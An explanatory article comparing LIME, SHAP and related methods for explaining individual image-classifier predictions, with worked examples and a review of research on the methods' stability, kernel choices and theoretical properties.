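# LIME, SHAP and Anchors compared with gradient-based explanations of image predictions

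## What it means to explain a single prediction

LIME, SHAP, Anchors, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. All five date from 2016 to 2018. Most of them also work on text and tables. In a typical image case, a model labels a photo of an animal standing in snow "wolf", and the user wants to know what in the photo led to that label.

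*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, describes a case of this kind that the researchers built on purpose. They trained a program to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photos, which they chose so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the program answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the program and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing the same photos with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned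 the snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photos a second time without explanations, and the researchers call the sample small, so the figures show what explanations are for but are weaker evidence of how much they help.

An explanation of this sort is about the program. "Because of the snow" correctly explained why that program gave its label, even though snow does not make an animal a wolf. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) point out in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that an explanation accounts for the label the algorithm gave, so it can be correct even when the label is wrong.

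### Labels and scores

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a number for each possible label. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines these numbers as lying between 0 and 1 and usually adding up to 1, in which case they form probabilities. The program then reports the label with the highest number.

A neural network usually gets there in two steps. It first computes a raw number for each label, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

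$$p_{\text{wolf}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{wolf}}}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of label $c$, and the sum runs over all the labels. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and the two can call for different explanations. Suppose the only labels are "wolf", with a logit of 2, and "husky", with a logit of 0. The probability of "wolf" is then about 0.88. If a patch of the photo lowers the husky logit to −1 and leaves the wolf logit unchanged, the probability of "wolf" rises to about 0.95. The patch therefore matters only when explaining the wolf probability, not the wolf logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, while Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability.

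The user also has to choose which label to explain. Usually it is the one the classifier reported, but as Štrumbelj and Kononenko point out, one can just as well explain the score of any other. The choice matters because people who ask "why wolf?" tend to have an alternative in mind. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) cite research on human explanation that found people mostly want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They criticise explanation methods in machine learning for often leaving the alternative unstated.

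### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Some models are simple enough that reading them gives a global explanation. A linear model with a few inputs can be read as a list of weights, and a shallow decision tree as a chart of yes-or-no questions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, say that the best explanation of such a model is the model itself.

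Štrumbelj and Kononenko give an example from data on *Titanic* passengers. Their classifier, a simple naive Bayes model, starts from the overall survival rate of 32% and predicts a 67% chance of survival for one passenger. The logarithm of its formula is a sum with one term for each fact about the passenger, so anyone can see what each fact contributed. Being a woman raised her chance a good deal, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

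Even when an image classifier is linear, its list of weights is too long to serve as an explanation. An image 224 pixels wide and high, a standard size for classifiers, consists of about 150,000 numbers, each with its own weight. Deep networks, which classify photos far better, are non-linear and have millions of parameters. They have to be explained after training, by a method that isn't part of their design. This is called post-hoc explanation, and all five methods work this way.

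Mucsányi and colleagues describe a trade-off between soundness and readability. A simple linear model that stands in for an entire network is readable but cannot be faithful everywhere, while the network itself is perfectly faithful but unreadable. Restricting the explanation to one input is a way round this, because a simple description then has to hold only near that input. It may not hold even there, however. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) warn in *Anchors* that a model can be extremely non-linear even close to a single input.

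Local explanations can also reveal exceptions that a global summary would average away. Baehrens and his co-authors trained a model to predict which chemical compounds cause mutations and examined its behaviour on 4,512 test compounds. For most compounds that contain an epoxide, a particular group of atoms, more of that group meant a higher predicted chance of causing mutations. For steroids with an epoxide, the effect was almost always slightly negative. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this group, so the local explanations had found a real exception. But a user who saw the explanation for only one steroid might wrongly conclude that the model ignores epoxides altogether, and an explanation of one photo carries the same risk.

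### What a method has to know about the model

A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It changes the photo, runs the classifier again and records the new score. A model-specific method uses something inside the model, so it works only on models that have it.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko argued for model-agnostic methods. Organisations replace their models with better ones of a different type, and if the explanation method works only with the old type, users have to learn a new kind of explanation each time. A model-agnostic method also lets them compare how two different models treat the same input. The argument for model-specific methods is that they can use information inside the network that a model-agnostic method can recover only by running the network many times, if at all.

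For images, the relevant internals are mostly those of a convolutional network, a neural network whose layers slide small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a pattern such as an edge, a patch of fur or, in later layers, something like an ear. Its output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Feature maps in late layers are coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, the last ones have only 7 by 7 cells for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the photo into square patches and let the representation of each patch draw on all the others through weights known as attention. A method designed for convolutional feature maps needs some adaptation to work with vision transformers.

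Both types of network have gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes with one of the inputs. For example, if raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the wolf score by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is 2. A network can compute the gradients for all pixels in a single backward pass through its layers, the same computation used to train it. A decision tree has no useful gradient, since its output stays constant and then jumps as an input changes.

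*Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) divides post-hoc methods for images into two groups. Methods in the first group perturb the input image and work with any image classifier. Those in the second pass information backwards from the output to the pixels, or weight the feature maps of the last layer, and need a suitable network. Not every method name fits neatly into one group. SHAP, for instance, has a version that works with any model and a faster one for deep networks.

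### Regions, masks and fills

Most of these methods produce an attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for how much it counted towards the prediction. An attribution drawn over the photo as a heat map is called a saliency map. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from explanation, which they use as a wider term that also covers rules, examples and descriptions of what would have changed the result. Anchors belongs in the wider category because it produces a rule.

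Single pixels make poor parts because there are too many of them and no single one means much to a person. Methods that alter the photo therefore tend to work with superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour whose borders follow the edges in the picture. A mask is then a list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible and which are hidden. Ten patches allow 1,024 different masks, and 50 patches allow about a million billion, so on real photos a method can only try a sample.

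An image classifier needs a colour at every pixel, whereas a cell in a table of data can be left empty. Hiding a patch of an image therefore means replacing it with something else, called the fill. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin painted hidden patches grey in their work on LIME and replaced them with another image in their work on Anchors. Mucsányi and colleagues also mention black, bright pink and a computer-generated guess at the background. The classifier responds to the fill as it would to any other content, so the choice of fill can change the explanation.

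### Four answers, and two forerunners

LIME answers the wolf question by running the classifier on many masked copies of the photo, fitting a simple model to the resulting scores, and presenting that model's weights as the explanation. SHAP divides the score among the regions using a rule for fair division from game theory. Anchors searches for a small set of regions such that the label almost never changes while they stay visible. Integrated gradients makes a map over the image from the network's gradients with respect to the pixels, and Grad-CAM makes one from the gradients with respect to the feature maps.

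Two of these ideas were in print by 2010. The 2009 paper by Baehrens and his colleagues defines the explanation of a yes-or-no prediction at an input $x_0$ as the gradient of the predicted probability $p$ at that point:

$$\eta_p(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}$$

Baehrens and colleagues explained a single prediction with the gradient of the class probability with respect to the input features. Each entry of the gradient gives the direction and strength of one feature's influence. In one test, a classifier had sorted 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits into twos and eights. It gave labels without probabilities, so the researchers fitted a second classifier to imitate it, checked that the two disagreed on only 2% of the test digits, and took the gradient of the second. Drawn as an image, the gradient for a "two" often showed which strokes to add and which to erase to make it an "eight".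 This early form of gradient explanation could therefore be used with any classifier, but it explained the copy rather than the original. The researchers also noted that the gradient is zero where the probability peaks, so it gives no direction there, even though the input may be a typical example of its class.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix a flaw in earlier model-agnostic methods, which measured a feature's contribution by ignoring that feature alone and observing the change in the prediction. Their counterexample is the logical expression "1 OR 1", whose result is certain to be 1 even if either one of the inputs is unknown. Judged one at a time, both inputs look irrelevant, although together they determine the result. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead considered every subset of the features and divided the result among them using the Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing what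 a group of players earns together. In the example, the expected result is 3/4 when neither input is known and 1 when both are. The formula splits the difference of 1/4 evenly, so each input receives 1/8. A photo can contain the same redundancy, for example when either of two ears would be enough for the label.

### A photo with three regions

The methods are easier to compare on a case small enough to check by hand. The following one is invented. A photo has three regions: the animal's head (H), its body (B) and the snow around it (S). Each letter stands for 1 when the region is visible and for 0 when grey covers it. The classifier's score for "wolf", on a scale from 0 to 1, is

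$$f(H, B, S) = 0.1 + 0.1H + 0.3S + 0.4HS$$

and the label is "wolf" when the score is at least 0.5. The letter B does not occur in the formula, so the body has no effect. The last term, $0.4HS$, adds something only when head and snow are both visible. All eight masks and their scores are as follows.

| H | B | S | Visible | "Wolf" score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing | 0.1 | not wolf |
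| 1 | 0 | 0 | head | 0.2 | not wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | body | 0.1 | not wolf |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | snow | 0.4 | not wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | head, body | 0.2 | not wolf |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | head, snow | 0.9 | wolf |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | body, snow | 0.4 | not wolf |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | the full photo | 0.9 | wolf |

The full photo scores 0.9, and a completely grey picture scores 0.1. With a real classifier, nobody has the formula, and an explanation is an attempt to describe something about it using scores like those in the table or gradients. Gradients also require the formula to accept inputs between 0 and 1, which can represent regions partly faded to grey. For example, the score is 0.65 when the head is faded halfway and the other two regions are fully visible.

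## The case for fitting a simple model around the prediction (LIME)

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction with a local surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near a single input.

Ribeiro and colleagues derived this design from their requirements for an explanation method. People must be able to read the explanation, which rules out a linear model with hundreds of weights. The explanation may also need to describe the input in different terms than the model uses. For example, a text classifier may turn words into long lists of numbers, but its explanation should still be about words. An explanation must also be locally faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behavior near the input. They did not require faithfulness everywhere, because that is hard to combine with readability when the model is complex. Finally, the method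 should work with any model, including types not yet invented.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, gives an example of why accuracy figures can be unreliable. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that the test posts shared, so testing on them did not expose the problem.

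### The objective

Let $f$ be the classifier's score for the label in question and $x$ the input. Let $G$ be a family of simple models, such as linear models or small decision trees. LIME picks the member $g$ of that family that minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ in the neighbourhood of $x$ defined by $\pi_x$. The complexity $\Omega$ might be the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

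In practice the surrogate is nearly always linear. Write $z'$ for a mask and $z$ for the altered photo that the mask produces. The surrogate gives each region a weight and adds up the weights of the visible ones, usually with a constant called the intercept. The loss is then a weighted sum of squared errors over all the sampled masks:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

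$D$ is a distance between the original and the altered input. The proximity kernel $\pi_x$ equals 1 for the original photo and falls towards 0 as more of the photo disappears. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. With a small width, only almost intact copies affect the fit.

Ribeiro and colleagues use $\Omega$ to set a hard limit of $K$ on the number of regions in the surrogate. Finding the best $K$ regions exactly would mean trying every combination, so they use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso uses it to select $K$ regions, then refits their weights by least squares, without the penalty.

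### From a photo to highlighted patches

The public LIME software departs from the original paper in a few details. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what it does with an image:

1. **Segment.** An algorithm called quickshift groups the pixels by colour and position into superpixels, typically around 100 of them.
2. **Draw masks.** The software flips a fair coin for each superpixel to decide whether it stays visible, and repeats this for 1,000 masks. The average mask hides half the photo.
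3. **Fill.** It paints each hidden superpixel in that superpixel's own average colour, unless the user picks a single colour for all of them. The original paper greyed them out.
4. **Query.** It runs the classifier on every altered copy and records the score for the chosen label.
5. **Weight.** It computes the kernel from the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, with a width of 0.25. The result depends only on the share of superpixels hidden. A copy with half of them hidden gets a weight of about 0.50, and a copy with 90% hidden gets about 0.02.
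6. **Fit.** It fits the linear model by ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the weights. Ridge shrinks the weights but does not set any of them to zero.
7. **Show.** It highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five. Superpixels that counted against the label can appear in a second colour.

Much of LIME's computing time goes to running the classifier. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Inception, a large image network of the period.

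### The three-region photo

The invented photo has only eight masks, so LIME can use all of them. The table gives the weights for head (H), body (B) and snow (S), fitted with three kernels and no ridge penalty.

| Kernel | H | B | S | Intercept | Surrogate's score for the full photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight masks count equally | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The software's default | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.87 |
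| Very narrow | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.90 |

With equal weighting, the weight of the head is the average score when the head is visible (0.55) minus the average when it is hidden (0.25). The surrogate gives the full photo 0.8, while the classifier gives it 0.9, and the surrogate is also off by 0.1 on every other mask. With a very narrow kernel, only the full photo and the three copies with one region hidden affect the fit. Hiding the head lowers the score by 0.5, hiding the snow lowers it by 0.7, and hiding the body changes nothing. This surrogate matches the classifier's score for the full photo exactly, but it gives the all-grey picture −0.3, which is impossible for a probability, when the classifier's score is 0.1.

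The three rows disagree because of the term $0.4HS$. Revealing the head adds 0.1 to the score when the snow is hidden and 0.5 when it is visible. A linear surrogate has room for only one number, and the kernel decides which mixture of the two it will be. All three fits still put the snow first, the head second and the body last. (The default kernel gives the body a weight of about 0.003, although the body has no effect at all.)

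### From one explanation to several

One explanation reveals little about the model as a whole, and a person can't read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, which chooses a handful of inputs for a person to look at. It first explains every input in a collection and gives each feature an overall importance, which is higher the more explanations the feature appears in. It then picks inputs one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most total importance from features not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

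The procedure works for text because the same word can appear in many documents, but a superpixel belongs to only one photo. The researchers suggested matching superpixels across photos by colour or similar properties, but left the problem open.

### The evidence from 2016

The LIME paper tested faithfulness most directly on models whose workings were already known. These were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs, using at most ten words for any one review. Each explanation method picked ten words, and the researchers counted how many of the words the model used were among them. LIME found more than 90% on average, for both types of model and both sets of reviews. The method of Baehrens and colleagues, which takes gradients of a second classifier fitted to the whole model, found far fewer. On the decision trees, a method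 that removed one word at a time also found far fewer, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

This is good evidence for simple models of text, but weaker evidence for images. A word is a ready-made feature that can be left out, while a superpixel depends on a segmentation algorithm, and hiding it means replacing its pixels with something else.

The researchers also tested whether explanations help people choose between models. They compared the newsgroup classifier with a version trained on cleaned-up posts. The original was more accurate on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new set of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, saw explanations from both and usually picked the cleaned version. They also usually picked it when shown the simpler word-removal explanations,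 though somewhat less often than with LIME. In another experiment, workers marked words they thought the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, which took each chain of participants under 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

The evidence for LIME on images was a demonstration and one small study. The demonstration used a picture that Inception labelled "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21. LIME highlighted different superpixels for each label, and those for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which suggested why the network had mistaken an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The researchers found this reassuring. But nobody knew independently which parts of the picture Inception had used, so the demonstration shows only that the explanation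 was plausible.

In the small wolf and husky study described earlier, most students noticed the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. Three people independently judged whether each student's answer mentioned snow, and the majority view was used. The classifier was a logistic regression on features from an early layer of Inception, and the researchers deliberately made it bad by training it on 20 hand-picked photos. It therefore had a single fault that occupied a visible area of the photo, the kind that highlighted patches are best suited to reveal.

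Sokol and Flach (2020) question the result for another reason in *LIMEtree*. The software's default is to fill a patch with its average colour. For snow, that colour is off-white, so the filled patch still looks like snow and LIME may misjudge how much the snow matters. This is a fair criticism of the default fill, but it weakens the husky study less, because the evidence that the classifier relied on snow came from how the researchers had trained and tested it, not from LIME. A fill that resembles snow would also tend to make the snow look less important.

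### Whether two runs agree

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same photo can give different explanations. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, measured this on 100 photos from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They kept the superpixels fixed, ran LIME with ten different random seeds and compared the top 20 superpixels from each run using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 masks per run, the index was only about 0.4.

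They traced the disagreement to the kernel. With 20 superpixels, a typical mask hides ten, and the kernel at that width gives it a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a mask that hides one superpixel gets only about $10^{-7}$. The masks then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so the ridge penalty dominates and pushes every coefficient towards zero, leaving a ranking that is largely noise.

However, these figures depend on how distance is measured. Tan and colleagues used ordinary straight-line distance, which the original paper suggests for images. Under the software's default, cosine distance, a half-hidden copy keeps a weight of about 0.50, so the collapse they describe does not occur. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) also reports a more favourable result. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, again with fixed superpixels, agreement between rankings was 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper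 counted only the ten superpixels that were strongest on average, which makes agreement easier, so the two results are not directly comparable. Together, they suggest that LIME can be very unstable or fairly stable depending on settings that many users never check.

More masks help, but they require more runs of the classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows. But their proof requires an enormous number of masks, which rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and exponentially as the kernel narrows.

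Tan and colleagues proposed drawing masks in proportion to their kernel weights, so that no run of the classifier is wasted. They proved that this gives the same explanation as LIME as the number of masks grows, and reported stable results from 200 to 400 masks. The gain is doubtful at a kernel width of 0.25, because by their formula only about two masks in a million would hide any of 20 superpixels, and nearly every copy would be the untouched photo. Such runs agree with one another but contain no information about the regions. In their results with 1,024 masks, agreement falls from 0.998 at that width to 0.661 at a width of 5. Another of their variants adds random noise to the photo instead of hiding patches, which makes it similar to a gradient method. Its agreement stays at about 0.91 at every width they tried.

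For tabular data, one remedy is to stop generating artificial inputs. *ITL-LIME* (2025) describes a method that fits the surrogate to real records, some of them borrowed from a related dataset. In one test, its lists of top features agreed perfectly between runs, compared with an agreement score of 0.79 for standard LIME. An older method that also uses real records agreed just as well but approximated the model less accurately. Perfect agreement does not show that the explanation has improved, because fixing the random seed also produces it. Sokol and Flach call that result an illusion of stability. Real records are also hard to use for photos, because two photos do not have the same superpixels.

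Even the standard version of LIME can give stable explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently picked the same features, among them race, age and number of prior offences.

### Kernel width

Even with unlimited masks, the explanation depends on the kernel width. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives exactly what LIME returns for tabular data when the model is linear. For tables, LIME divides each column's values into a few ranges and counts a feature as present when its altered value stays in the original range. Much of the result is reassuring, since the weights are proportional to the model's gradient and features the model ignores get a weight of zero.

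The proportions, however, differ between features and change with the kernel. In Garreau and von Luxburg's example, the model is $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$, and eight other features have no effect. Although $x_1$ and $x_2$ have equally strong effects, LIME gives them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 when the kernel width is 1. At a width of 0.53, the second weight falls to zero, so the explanation omits half of the model. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that the exact size of a weight deserves little attention, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

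A wide neighbourhood can also lead LIME to select features that matter elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues built data with eight features. Three of them determined which of six zones a point belonged to, and each zone had its own three features that determined the label. They ran LIME 100 times on a point from each zone. In several zones, it mostly selected the features that separate the zones and missed those that determined the label there. When they cut the spread of the samples to a tenth for one of these points, LIME found the right features. They recommend choosing the spread deliberately, based on whether the explanation should be local or more global.

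For images, the kernel width can change which region ranks highest. Suppose a score is $0.3P + 0.5QR$ for three regions $P$, $Q$ and $R$. With all masks weighted equally, $P$ gets 0.30 and the other two get 0.25 each. With a very narrow kernel, $P$ still gets 0.30 but the others get 0.50 each. Both results are correct, but the first measures a region's average effect over all masks, while the second measures the effect of removing it from the intact photo.

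### Where the borders of the patches fall

Garreau and Mardaoui studied a very simple classifier that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of about 1. If the borders divide it among $p$ superpixels, each gets about

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,p-1}}$$

When a shape is split across several superpixels, hiding any one of them destroys the shape, so each superpixel makes a difference only in the masks where all the others are visible. With two superpixels each gets a weight of 1/2, and with five each gets 1/16, even though the classifier is the same and the shape is equally decisive. A large object cut into many superpixels can therefore look less important than a small one that fits inside one. The researchers confirmed the formula by running LIME on an image of a handwritten digit.

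Segmentation is harder still for images of documents, where the structure comes from the page layout rather than from patches of similar colour. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines LIME on such images. Other researchers have proposed segmentations learned from data, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) cites one for images. No segmentation solves a problem that Ribeiro and colleagues raised themselves. If a model labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tone, showing and hiding patches can't explain the label.

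### When a sum does not fit

Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled masks and reporting this to the user. The software returns $R^2$, the share of the variation in the scores that the surrogate accounts for. For the three-region photo with equal weighting, $R^2$ is 0.89, which is high even though the surrogate does not capture the interaction between head and snow at all. Tan and colleagues found values close to zero for their photos at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

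Sokol and Flach show the same difficulty on a real photo of a husky, which a later version of Inception labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important superpixels weights of about 0.4 and 0.3. When every other superpixel was painted in its average colour, the probability was still 77% with only the first intact and 81% with both. Taken literally, the second superpixel's weight of 0.3 implies a much bigger rise. The rise was small partly because the fill left much of the dog recognisable, and partly because neighbouring superpixels carry overlapping information, which a sum of separate weights cannot represent.

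They therefore replaced the linear model with a regression tree, which splits the masks by whether a superpixel is visible and predicts one score for each final group. A tree that splits on the snow and then on the head reproduces all eight scores of the three-region photo. One tree can also predict scores for several labels, so users can ask why the classifier chose "wolf" over "husky" without comparing two separate explanations.

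Sokol and Flach add a step that corrects the tree's scores. For each final group, they run the classifier on the mask that hides the fewest superpixels and assign its score to the whole group. The tree is guaranteed to match the classifier only on those masks. If the tree for the three-region photo split on the snow alone, the group without snow would get 0.2, the score of the copy that shows the head and body. The all-grey picture belongs to the same group, but its true score is 0.1.

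In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg found that standard LIME can give misleading explanations of models that, like decision trees, divide the input space into blocks and give a constant output in each. Recent work has mainly responded with more flexible surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the linear model with a tree trained like a neural network. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports that its non-linear surrogate imitated three types of classifier with significantly smaller errors than LIME, and that the errors varied less between inputs. The tests used tables of data, so it is unclear how much such a surrogate would improve on LIME for photos. They also measured how accurately the surrogate imitated the classifier, but a more accurate surrogate may be harder to read, and readability was the first requirement LIME's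 designers set.

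## The case for dividing the prediction by Shapley values (SHAP)

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) keeps the form of LIME's surrogate, with one weight per region, but computes the weights differently. LIME's weights depend on settings such as the kernel width, which its designers or users pick by judgement. Lundberg and Lee instead listed properties the weights should have and looked for weights that have them. They arrived at the Shapley value, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used to explain single predictions.

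### Orders of arrival

Suppose someone starts from the all-grey picture and reveals the photo's regions one at a time, crediting each region with the change in the score when it appears. The credits always add up to the full photo's score minus the grey picture's score. But each region's credit depends on the order, since the head in the three-region photo adds more once the snow is visible. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

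| Order of appearance | Credit to H | Credit to B | Credit to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, B, S | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| H, S, B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B, H, S | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| B, S, H | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| S, H, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| S, B, H | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0** | **0.5** |

The three averages and the base value, which is the grey picture's score of 0.1, add up to 0.9, the score of the full photo.

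The general formula groups the orders by what has appeared before the feature in question. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ features, $T$ any set of features that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(T)$ the value function, meaning the model's output when only the features in $T$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

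The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the set $T$. The fraction is the share of all $M!$ orders in which exactly the members of $T$ come before $i$. The members of $T$ can be arranged in $|T|!$ ways, and the features after $i$ can be arranged in $(M-|T|-1)!$ ways. For the head, the empty set and the set of body and snow each have a weight of 1/3, while the body alone and the snow alone each have a weight of 1/6. The weighted sum is again 0.3.

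### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee require attributions to have three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero, which makes no difference for a photo whose regions are all visible. Consistency means that if revealing the head adds at least as much to a new model's output as to the old model's, whichever other regions are visible, then the head's attribution must not fall.

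Their theorem states that, once the rule for turning masks into inputs is fixed, only one additive explanation has all three properties, and its weights are the Shapley values. Any other additive method must therefore sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME's weights for the three-region photo added up to 0.80, 1.02 or 1.20 depending on the kernel, although revealing the whole photo raises the score by 0.8.

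The theorem rests on a 1985 result by Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features with the same effect in every combination must get the same attribution. Symmetry seems to be needed to exclude rules that favour one order of revealing the features, although Lundberg and Lee argue that it is redundant in their setting and leave it off their list. For example, a rule that always revealed the head first, then the body, then the snow would give them 0.1, 0 and 0.7. These credits add up correctly, and the rule breaks none of the three properties as worded above.

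Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof of Shapley's original theorem, which uses symmetry explicitly. The proof is easy to follow for the invented photo, whose formula is a constant plus three pieces: $0.1H$, $0.3S$ and $0.4HS$. Only the head affects the first piece, so the head gets all 0.1, and likewise the snow gets all 0.3 of the second. The last piece needs both regions and treats them alike, so symmetry gives them 0.2 each. Another axiom, additivity, requires the attributions for a sum of pieces to be the sums of the attributions for each piece, so the head gets 0.3 in total and the snow gets 0.5. Every value function breaks up into pieces of this kind in exactly one way, so the axioms determine the attributions for every model.

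Local accuracy helps when superpixel borders cut through an object. In Garreau and Mardaoui's example of a classifier that needs a complete shape, LIME's weights shrink quickly as the shape is cut into more pieces, whereas the Shapley value of each of $p$ pieces is $1/p$. If the shape is cut into five superpixels, their weights add up to 5/16 with LIME and 1 with SHAP, so cutting up the shape doesn't reduce its total apparent importance under SHAP.

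The theorem leaves the choice of value function open. Suppose the fill were off-white instead of grey and the classifier took it for snow. Hiding the snow would then change nothing, so the base value would be 0.4, the head would get 0.5, and the snow would get 0. These attributions have every property that Lundberg and Lee require, as do 0.3 and 0.5 for the same photo and classifier. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the product of two numbers, where changing the reference point changes the attributions from an even split to all or nothing. They call this disagreement without error, because each answer is correct for its own comparison. For tabular data, the main choice is between a conditional value function, which fills gaps with values that fit the known features, and an interventional one, which ignores that fit.

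### KernelSHAP

Averaging over orders looks very different from fitting a surrogate to random masks. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression nevertheless returns the Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses this kernel, where $|z'|$ is the number of visible regions:

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The resulting method is called KernelSHAP. Its kernel gives infinite weight to the mask that hides everything and the mask that hides nothing, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on those two. The regression fits the remaining masks as well as it can under that constraint.

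With three regions, the kernel gives each of the other six masks a weight of 1/3, so they all count equally. Write $h$, $b$ and $s$ for the weights of head, body and snow. The intercept must be 0.1, and $h + b + s$ must be 0.8. The copy that shows only the head scores 0.1 above the base, so its squared error is $(h - 0.1)^2$. The copy that shows the body and snow scores 0.3 above the base, while the surrogate predicts $b + s$, which the constraint turns into $0.8 - h$. Its squared error is therefore $(h - 0.5)^2$. Treating the other masks the same way gives the total to minimise:

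$$(h-0.1)^2 + (h-0.5)^2 + 2b^2 + (s-0.3)^2 + (s-0.7)^2$$

The minimum is at $h = 0.3$, $b = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, which are also the averages over orders. Each weight is halfway between what the region adds when it appears first and what it adds when it appears last. These halfway points already add up to the required 0.8. With another classifier they might not, and the constraint would then spread the difference evenly over the three regions.

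LIME's kernel treats the masks quite differently. For a photo with ten regions, the weight of a single mask is as follows.

| Regions hidden | LIME's default kernel | Shapley kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.0014 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

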